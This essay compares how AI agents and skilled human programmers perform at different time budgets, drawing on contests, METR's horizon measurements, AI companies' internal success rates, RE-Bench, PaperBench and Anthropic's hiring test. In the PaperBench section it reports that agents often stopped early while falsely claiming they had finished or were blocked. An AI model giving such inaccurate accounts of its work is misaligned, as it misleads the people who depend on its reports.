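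If those shares hold for ten people with a 2.3-fold spread, the fastest person on a given task is typically 3.6 times as fast as the geometric mean on that task, but only about 2.3 times as fast on the next one. If a company has a long enough record to identify its best single engineer, that person will be about 2.8 times as fast on average. A 16-hour horizon becomes 5.8 hours in that engineer's time, compared with 4.4 hours for the composite of the fastest person on each task.

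A well-chosen specialist should fall between 2.8 and 3.6. Jørgensen treats the variation within a developer as random, but each person did each task only once, so his figure combines luck with knowledge of a particular kind of task, such as having fixed a similar bug before. Managers can use that knowledge when they assign work, but separating it from luck would require people to do several tasks of each kind.

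All of this assumes that everyone finishes. In another of Jørgensen's samples, only 15 of 100 professional developers produced an acceptable solution to the hardest of five tasks. Those 15 worked at similar speeds, with the 90th percentile only 1.26 times as productive as the 10th. A developer picked at random from that sample has a 15% chance of being able to do the task, while the chance that a group includes at least one who can is 39% for three developers and 80% for ten. So on hard tasks, the best of ten developers is ahead mainly because a group of ten probably includes someone who can do the task.

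### Programming contests

Contests let AI systems compete with some of the world's fastest programmers under the same time limit. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds an annual final in two divisions. The algorithm division has several problems, each with an exact solution. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the best score they can on a single optimization problem with no known perfect answer.

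Contestants in the ten-hour heuristic final of 2025 could resubmit every five minutes without penalty, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won with 1.81 trillion points. A model from OpenAI, which sponsored the event, came second with 1.65 trillion. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts Dębiak's margin at about 9.5%. The model beat ten other people according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), though a later count says eleven.

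OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. The heuristic contest ran over two days, with no submissions overnight, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) based the final ranking on test cases that contestants hadn't seen. The organizers had picked a problem they thought would favor people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. By that guess, the crossover budget for this problem, if there is one, would be at least several days.

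AtCoder's algorithm final gave 12 people and OpenAI's system seven hours to solve five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best person solved three and scored 4,300. The system took hours on the two hardest problems, whereas in earlier contests it had typically solved everything in under an hour.

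This result also applies to a composite of the best person for each problem. A contest normally ranks individuals, and the best contestant overall needn't be the best on every problem. But nobody in this final solved problems C or E, so if the twelve finalists had pooled their best solution to each problem, they would still have scored only 4,300, the total for the other three problems under the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026).

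The comparison is less certain for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialized version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The winning student scored 498.27. There were nearly 400 contestants, according to *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The model therefore beat the best student, but adding up the highest student score on each problem would give at least 498.27 and could give more than 535.4.

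Ginsburg's results also show how much a system can gain from repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model scored 291 points after training, well below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It scored 468 when it could generate, evaluate and refine many different solutions. A student with the same number of hours can't write dozens of programs at once.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only completely correct solutions counted, and speed broke ties. According to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for second place. These included one that no university team solved, but teams did solve both of the problems that Gemini missed. The Decoder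 reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12.

An AI agent has won a coding contest against hundreds of people, but its overall record suggests that it was still some way behind the best individual competitors. In December 2025, an agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, took first place among 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. It made more than 4,700 calls to two commercial models and cost about $1,300. But its rating, which reflects its results across contests, was equal to 66th place among active users. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent had finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a contest in May 2025. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests, said that the agent had tended to do especially well in short ones.

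### Reverse engineering

Security analysts often have to work out what a program does without its source code, which is called reverse engineering. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with people on two such tasks, one involving a custom network protocol and the other an encrypted file manager. Each task had seven points for specific things an analyst should discover. The human results came from 48 people in an earlier study. For each task, Doria and colleagues ranked these people by points per unit of time and used the top ten as the reference.

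This is a demanding standard because the top ten could be different people for each task, and Doria and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, so they include some who were lucky. Each agent had five runs per task, and the comparison used its average score rather than its best.

| | Protocol task (of 7) | File manager task (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
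| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

With so few runs, an ordinary statistical test could easily miss a real difference. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out the agent being more than one point worse than the top ten. All three of these models passed on both tasks. They averaged about 11 minutes per task, while the top ten people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other, making the models 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast. The models had this lead even though the top ten were ranked by points per unit of time, which favors fast people.

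The other six models did worse, and none passed on both tasks. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.2 out of 7 points on the protocol task. Doria and colleagues had grouped it with GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as "frontier" models, and the group failed the test on that task. The result therefore holds only for particular models on two small programs. People also averaged 6.7 points on the protocol task, so an agent had almost no room to show that it was better.

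GPT-5.1 graded the agents' written answers, so the grading could favor AI. It agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of the 200 decisions checked. Occasional grading errors are unlikely to explain the result, since the three models scored two to three points above the middle group.

### What contests leave out

A contest problem comes with a complete statement and an exact scoring rule, so an agent can write a program, score it and try again hundreds of times. Much of an engineer's work is deciding what the program should do, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the result is good. This difference may partly explain why OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks in the same year that its system beat every finalist in a seven-hour contest.

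Contest programs are also small and new. In the reverse-engineering study, the strongest agents did well by reading broadly across the whole program, and they never filled more than 6% of their context window, the amount of text they can hold at once. Real programs can be far larger. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, wouldn't fit in a window of a million tokens.

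Nobody has to maintain a contest entry afterwards, either. In the heuristic final, AtCoder tests each contestant's last valid submission, and the result doesn't depend on whether another programmer could understand or extend the code. In a company, a quick fix may be worse than a slow one if it makes later changes harder.

Long experience with one codebase may also put the best person much further ahead than contests suggest. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan that followed almost 200 programmers working on the same application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the top programmer alone completed 8.3%, about 16 times the average share. Some of the programmers didn't work on the application full time, so these figures don't show how much faster the top programmer was. In a contest, everyone sees the problem for the first time, but a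 newcomer to this application, human or AI, would have lacked the context that the top programmer had built up.

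## How much faster are engineers at leading AI companies?

On short jobs in code they know well, engineers at leading AI companies are probably five to twenty times as fast as the professionals METR timed on its tasks. On a task new to everyone, they are probably about twice as fast. Both figures are inferences, because METR publishes no separate timings for these engineers. The higher figure is based on METR's staff working on their own code, and the lower one on studies of ordinary programmers.

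The two situations differ in context. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the maintainer of a software package who reads a bug report may remember a similar bug and know which file to open and whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally skilled outsider has to find all of this out. Engineers keep their skill when they change employers, but most of their context is useless in the new job.

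### The advantage from skill

Thomas Kwa expects frontier engineers to be faster than baseliners, but his January note for METR doesn't estimate by how much. The studies of programmers in the previous section allow a guess. Suppose a typical frontier engineer is better than nine in ten skilled professionals, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. About 64% of the variation between programmers lasts from one task to the next, so the standard deviation of the lasting part is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ times the total. With the 2.3-fold spread between METR's baseliners, the engineer's speed relative to a typical baseliner is

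$$2.3^{\,1.28 \times 0.8} \approx 2.3$$

With the 1.56-fold spread among Jørgensen's Norwegian professionals, engineers at leading AI companies would be 1.6 times as fast as the baseliners. An AI agent's 16-hour horizon in baseliners' time would be between 7 and 10 hours in these engineers' time.

The assumption about nine in ten could be wrong in either direction. METR's baseliners are mostly graduates of top universities, so engineers at leading AI companies may be less far ahead of them than assumed. But someone who trains large models every week has probably solved many problems like the machine-learning tasks in METR's suite, and would be further ahead on those.

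### METR's experiment with its own code

METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little context, so they can't be used to measure how much context helps. To test that, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (written requests for a repair or change) from a repository of METR's analysis code. The issues described work that METR needed done, and they couldn't have been in the models' training data. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so there were six tasks.

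The repository's maintainers recorded how long they took on the tasks. Outside contractors attempted some of the tasks, and three AI models attempted all of them, between 5 and 12 times each. Maintainers then graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

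| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Double request, first part | 235 min | not timed | | 0 | 0 |
| Double request, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
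| A further request | 20 min | not timed | | 0 | 0 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The third model, GPT-4o, averaged 0.35 on the plotting task and almost nothing elsewhere.

The paper's range of 5 to 18 comes from four pairs of times, one of them from a slightly different version of the task. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. The lowest ratio is a lower bound, because the contractor's solution still wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes. The other three ratios, from 14 to 19, all come from tasks that took a maintainer five minutes.

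The request to reweight runs consisted of a short title and one sentence, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data. Someone who had worked on the code would know which function the sentence referred to and what the weights should be. A contractor first had to work out what the code was resampling, and contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques either. Kwa and colleagues give "what is bootstrapping again?" as an example of the questions contractors had. The ratio therefore includes differences in knowledge as well as familiarity with the repository, and the experiment can't separate them. If METR's staff were about twice as fast on unfamiliar work, the remaining factor of six would be due to context.

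The agents, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase. None of them produced a fully acceptable solution to the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts, although it was one of the quickest tasks for a maintainer.

The results for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, support the paper's conclusion that contractors' times are the better guide to how agents do. If o1's success curve has a slope of 0.84, as in the earlier example, it should have succeeded on the four timed tasks about 80% of the time based on the maintainers' times, or about 34% based on the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43, much closer to the prediction from the contractors' times, though this is an average of two high scores and two zeros.

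Context also made people better at judging solutions. When different maintainers graded the same work, the correlation between their scores was 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes to grade each solution, while contractors took 8.

### Converting a horizon into a maintainer's hours

The earlier range of 53 minutes to 3.2 hours of a maintainer's time came from dividing a 16-hour horizon by 18 and by 5. Dividing it by the average ratio of 12 gives 1 hour 20 minutes.

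These figures are predictions about a company's own work. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and have no maintainers, so no one could do them 18 times as fast by knowing the codebase. The agent should have an even chance of completing a job that takes a maintainer the converted time, if the job is as clearly specified as METR's tasks.

But a uniform ratio may be the wrong way to describe the difference. In the four timed pairs, the contractor took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainer. That looks like a fixed start-up cost of about 80 minutes for learning how the repository works. The two explanations predict very different times for longer jobs:

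| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time if 12 times as long | Contractor's time with an 80-minute start-up cost | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 1 hour | 1 hour 25 min | 69 to 93 min |
| 20 min | 4 hours | 1 hour 40 min | 113 min, unfinished |
| 235 min | 47 hours | 5 hours 15 min | no contractor's time |

If the start-up time really were fixed, an agent's 16-hour horizon would still equal 14 hours 40 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR has some further evidence for a fixed start-up time from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were shorter than contractors' times, especially on the easiest issues, as they would be if contractors needed start-up time on every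 task.

The true relationship is probably somewhere in between. A bigger job usually involves more of the codebase, so a contractor has more to learn, and a maintainer can avoid approaches that have already failed. But a contractor who stays for a second job doesn't have to learn everything again. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new hires start to be productive after about a month, partly because they have picked up context by then. A contractor's time for the 235-minute task would have been the most useful measurement in the experiment, because the two explanations' predictions for it differ by a factor of nine.

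### What AI companies report about their own work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks from their staff's work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses these results to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are "badly misleading" about what AI can currently do.

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026, grouping tasks by how long a person would need and separating those that agents completed alone from those they completed with help. In an essay that month, Naam reported that agents working alone succeeded at 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon over the first seven months of the year was also roughly 15 minutes. On tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies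 on AI Coding Agents For More Work*.

At the same time, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is compatible with an unaided 80% horizon of 15 minutes, because a researcher who checks in every hour can keep an agent on course through a job it would fail alone.

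OpenAI's November figures, described earlier, are also for agents working alone. OpenAI describes both the task lengths and the success rates as estimates, so the hours don't come from timing people, whereas most of METR's do. Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. The table includes two rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the figures.

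| Kind of task at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

These rates measure how well agents replace a person, not how much they help one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a 2024 model with a mid-career engineer's help. All but one preferred the new model.

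Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from the chart. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

Anthropic's figures can't be converted into a horizon because they group tasks by how much its model Claude contributed and don't include how long the tasks were. In September, Naam reported that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks and completed none autonomously.

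### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam puts these 80% horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He compares them with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five more points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon. The estimates come to about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its 80% horizon, and about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times as long.

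Those estimates are plausible. The best agents have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer tasks, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which gives an 80% horizon of about 6.7 to 10 hours.

OpenAI's October results also support the other side of the comparison. The curve drawn earlier through the two published success rates has a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 133 minutes, so its 80% horizon is

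$$133 \text{ minutes} \times 4^{-1/0.66} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}$$

This matches Naam's figure, but partly by luck, because the two were calculated differently. Naam raised his number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The curve is based on unadjusted results for tasks of two to eight hours, extended down to 16 minutes.

The gap is real, but its size depends on the required success rate. It is about 18-fold at 50% success and nearly twice as large at 80%. The gap is larger at 80% because success at OpenAI falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and even very short tasks often fail.

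The choice also affects Naam's claim that the gap is growing rapidly. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. By October, the 80% horizon had grown by about 30%, while the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold. Compared with the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the gap at 50% went from about 14-fold to 18-fold, a change well within the measurement error, while the gap at 80% roughly tripled.

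Some failures probably have little to do with a task's length, because an unclear request or a broken tool can make a five-minute task fail as easily as a five-hour one. If one task in ten at OpenAI were impossible as written, agents' success rate on the rest would be 51% for tasks of two to four hours and 39% for tasks of four to eight. Their 50% horizon would rise by about a third, to three hours, and their 80% horizon by about 60%, from 16 to 26 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor measure of how well agents handle long tasks when this many tasks are unclear or broken. It's still the right measure for someone deciding what they can safely delegate.

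### How much of the gap comes from faster engineers?

Part of the gap disappears if OpenAI and Google measured their tasks in their own researchers' time. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the people who timed METR's tasks, but points out that the factors of 33 and 41 are well above ten. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave factors of 3.3 and 4.1 to explain. The table shows how much of the gap remains under different interpretations of METR's experiment.

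| | Gap before conversion | Left at 5-fold | Left at 12-fold | Left at 18-fold | Left with an 80-minute start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50% horizon | 18 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 11 |
| OpenAI, 80% horizon | 33 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Google, 80% horizon | 41 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

If the ratio is 12 for tasks of every length, engineers' greater speed explains most of the gap in every row. If the difference is instead a fixed start-up time, their speed explains most of the gap at 80% success, where tasks are so short that 80 minutes makes a large difference, but little of it at 50%. If the estimates describe an average outside engineer's time, no conversion applies, and something else must explain the whole gap.

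The kind of work could easily make a large difference to how long a task AI agents can complete. Kwa's note reports that METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Within OpenAI, the success rate was 79% at monitoring and 25% at writing code for systems that run models. The October curve would predict a gap that large for a 40-fold difference in task length, though some of the gap may arise because monitoring tasks are shorter. METR's suite also favors work that a program can score, and AI companies can train their models on that kind of work. Kwa thinks it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating real-world performance at least somewhat.

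Companies also judge work more strictly than METR's benchmark, which accepts whatever passes an automatic check. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their solutions as a whole. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the same problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A task also doesn't count as an unaided success if a researcher had to intervene, even though a human colleague could ask a question halfway through without it counting as a failure.

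Nobody has published how often people succeed at OpenAI's tasks under the same rule. The curve for METR's baseliners predicts 42% success on benchmark tasks of about three hours and 33% on tasks of just under six hours. OpenAI reported almost the same rates for agents in October, 46% and 35%. A success rate below half therefore isn't evidence by itself that agents are worse than people. The comparison doesn't show that agents are as good as contractors either, because the tasks are different and the baseliners often gave up early.

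OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks they choose. The choice could also affect how good the agents look at any given time. They would look better if researchers kept the hardest work for themselves, and worse if researchers did quick, familiar jobs themselves and delegated the awkward ones.

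Errors in the estimated task lengths also affect the measured horizon. If researchers forget to allow for debugging and estimate two hours for tasks that take four, the agents' true horizon is twice the reported one. Random errors mix long tasks in with short ones, which flattens the success curve. Random errors as large as those in METR's own estimates would flatten a slope of 0.84 to about 0.74 and shorten the 80% horizon by about a fifth, but leave the 50% horizon almost unchanged.

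Naam is right that METR's hours aren't hours of an AI researcher's ordinary work. METR says much the same, and Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecast expected a gap too. In September he wrote that his comparison wasn't like for like. But his stronger claim, that the company data prove the charts wrong, doesn't follow, because a difference in whose time is used could explain anything from none of the gap to nearly all of it.

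OpenAI could narrow that range by giving a few dozen of these tasks to outside contractors and to researchers on other teams. The contractors' times would show how much OpenAI's hours differ from METR's. The other researchers have similar skill but less context, so their times would show how much of a frontier engineer's speed depends on knowing the project.

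## Who does better with two hours, eight hours or several days?

On well-defined research-engineering tasks, AI agents do better than skilled people when both have two hours. In late 2024, people caught up at about eight hours and were well ahead with a larger budget. Agents have improved a great deal since then. At least one has beaten people who had a week, though the agent worked for many more hours and the result comes from a company's own test.

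The hours in these comparisons are time budgets, whereas the hours in OpenAI's success rates measure task length. An agent that fails a six-hour task may have stopped after twenty minutes. To find out who does better with eight hours, an evaluator has to give people and agents the same task, limit both to eight hours and compare the results.

### METR's experiment with 61 experts

METR made this comparison using RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems. One problem is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

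The tasks are open-ended. People and agents start from code that works poorly and improve it as much as they can. Each task has its own raw score $s$, so METR puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw scores of the starting code and a strong reference solution. If the starting code scores 20 and the reference solution 80, a solution that scores 50 gets 0.5. Work no better than the starting code gets 0, and work that beats the reference solution gets more than 1. In eight hours, 82% of the experts' attempts scored above 0, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

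| Total budget per task | Result with the models of late 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The fourfold lead at two hours is less impressive than it sounds. Every expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score shows their progress a quarter of the way through. Someone with eight hours can sensibly spend the first two reading the code and preparing an experiment. With a two-hour deadline, they would probably have looked for a quick improvement first. Also, when the smaller score is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot.

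The 32 hours are a total over separate attempts, of which only the best counts. For people, this means four eight-hour attempts. For an agent, it could mean sixteen two-hour runs or 64 half-hour runs. A budget of $T$ hours allows $k = T/t$ runs of $t$ hours each. Wijk and colleagues tried several models, agent designs and time budgets, and the headline figures are for the best agents.

With about ten human attempts per task, an evaluator can estimate the best of four by averaging over every possible group of four. If the attempts are ranked from worst (1) to best ($n$), the attempt ranked $i$ gets the weight

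$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For $n = 10$ and $k = 4$, the best attempt gets 40% of the weight and the second best gets 27%, so the human score at 32 hours depends mostly on the two best people at each task.

A group of four is also more likely than one person to include someone exceptional. If each attempt has a 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four does is 67%, by the best-of-k formula given earlier. So the experts' lead at 32 hours shows what a company could get by having four experts work separately for a day and keeping the best result. One expert working for four days might do better, by building on their earlier work, or worse, if they started with a bad idea.

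These results are now out of date. For an eight-hour task, the success curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.84, predicts an 11% chance of success for o1 and 79% for a current agent with a 40-hour horizon. Success on a RE-Bench task means reaching the experts' average score, so the current agent should do at least as well as the average expert with eight hours in about four attempts out of five. This prediction comes from a curve fitted to many kinds of task, and it doesn't show how the agent would compare with the best of four experts.

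METR has also moved on to other tests of AI research ability. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release using five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). This kind of task is useful for testing strong agents because a faster solution is always possible.

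### Why the lead changes hands

An agent reads a codebase in minutes and starts changing it, but after a while its changes stop helping. A person spends the first hours learning how the code works, then keeps finding improvements for much longer than the agent does. The crossover budget is the amount of time at which their scores are equal.

Suppose an agent's score rises towards a ceiling of 0.6 and covers half of the remaining distance every 1.25 hours. A person makes no progress for the first 1.25 hours, then covers half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1.2 every six hours. With a budget of $T$ hours, their scores are

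$$A(T) = 0.6\left(1 - 2^{-T/1.25}\right)$$

$$H(T) = 1.2\left(1 - 2^{-(T-1.25)/6}\right) \quad \text{for } T > 1.25$$

| Budget | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.26 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 8 hours | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 16 hours | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 32 hours | 0.60 | 1.17 |

The curves cross at 7.1 hours. The numbers are invented, but they give roughly the same ratios as RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours. For simplicity, each budget is one long session. The next table shows how the crossover budget changes when the agent or the person improves.

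| Change | Crossover budget |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 hours |
| Agent twice as fast, same ceiling | 7.2 hours |
| Agent's ceiling rises to 0.9 | 13.2 hours |
| Agent's ceiling rises to 1.1 | 22.8 hours |
| Agent's ceiling rises to 1.2 | None: the agent is always ahead |
| Person twice as fast, at reading as well as working | 2.8 hours |

After seven hours, the agent is already close to its ceiling and a person is still far from theirs, so doubling the speed of each would barely help the agent but would help the person a lot. A person's horizon depends on their speed times their budget, so a frontier engineer would overtake the agent much earlier than an ordinary professional would.

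Agents gain most from a higher ceiling, and the effect grows as the ceiling rises. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about six hours to the crossover budget, the point at which people overtake the agent. Going from 0.9 to 1.1 adds nearly ten more, and at 1.2 there is no crossover. So if the crossover budget is eight hours for one generation of agents, we shouldn't assume it will rise at a fixed rate. A few generations later, people might not overtake the agent at any budget.

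### Two days on a research paper

People also trailed agents at first and later overtook them in *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark with larger tasks. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and agents to rebuild the experiments in a machine-learning paper without the original code. A rubric divides each paper into specific requirements, about 400 on average, and the score is the weighted share that a submission meets. Neither people nor agents see the rubric while they work, whereas most RE-Bench tasks come with a program that can score the work at any point.

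OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. It assigned them papers they felt confident about, and three people attempted each of four papers. They worked part-time. After a week, OpenAI graded the attempts and let only the best of the three at each paper continue, for up to three more weeks.

OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still working to understand the paper, but moved ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers for which someone worked the full 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

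This comparison favors people in two ways. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over three runs. They also had 48 hours, while o1's longest runs lasted 36. o1 had stopped improving long before its 36 hours were up, so more time would probably have added little. Taking the best of its three runs would help more. If its scores vary independently from paper to paper, the reported standard errors imply a gain of very roughly two to five points, compared with a gap of nearly 15.

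The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so they represent less than six full days of human effort. The people could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the comparison is partly between an agent and people with AI help.

Part of o1's plateau came from the program that ran it. In the basic setup, agents could stop early, and most models often did, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. With this setup and a 12-hour limit, o1 scored 13.2% over all 20 papers. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work in small steps, which raised its score to 24.4% with the same time limit. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised the score only to 26.0%.

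Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1% with the program that had helped o1. An evaluator who used only one of the two programs would have ranked the models differently and put their crossover with people at a different point.

OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model, but it had little reason to invent a result that favored people. The small sample of four papers and eight people is a more serious problem. It is enough to show that people overtook o1, but the 24-hour figure is only a rough guide to when that happens on other papers.

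### Anthropic's hiring test

Since early 2024, Anthropic has given applicants for its performance-engineering team a take-home programming test. They rewrite code for a simulated chip so that it runs in as few clock cycles as possible. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that by May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have done better to delegate the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He reports that Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result.

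Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, partly because a shorter test was easier to schedule. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within that limit. Applicants typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, which gave Claude an advantage they couldn't easily overcome by working harder.

| Attempt at the second version | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
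|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Best person in two hours, approximately | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved program | 1,363 |

With unlimited time, the fastest human solution was substantially better than any of Claude's. Hume doesn't give that solution's cycle count or say how long it took to write, so the test shows only that people's best solution overtakes Claude's at some point above two hours. His account dates from January 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

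The two-hour and unlimited-time human figures are both the best results anyone achieved, and more than 1,000 people have taken some version of the test. A typical applicant would have fallen behind Claude much earlier and might never have caught up. The person with the best two-hour result also relied heavily on Claude 4.

Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving after two hours, but more slowly. Extending its time from two hours to 11.5 saved 92 cycles, about 6%. In its ordinary session, it stopped improving for a while because it wrongly believed that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. Most people make the same mistake. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick that gets around the limit and continued improving.

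Hume also found a kind of problem on which people were ahead at the same two-hour limit. He first replaced the test with a difficult problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a chip, but Claude solved it when he let it think for longer. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with this problem, so the model had probably seen a lot of relevant material in training. He then wrote puzzles that used a tiny, unusual instruction set. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a medium-hard one, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform it. People can therefore be ahead at almost any time budget on sufficiently unusual work, even if they need more than two hours to overtake the model on familiar work.

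These are Anthropic's own results, reported by the person who designed the test. Anthropic has published the original version, so other people can at least check how well they do on it, but the published test may also end up in the training data of later models.

### A 52-fold speed-up, and a week of research

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

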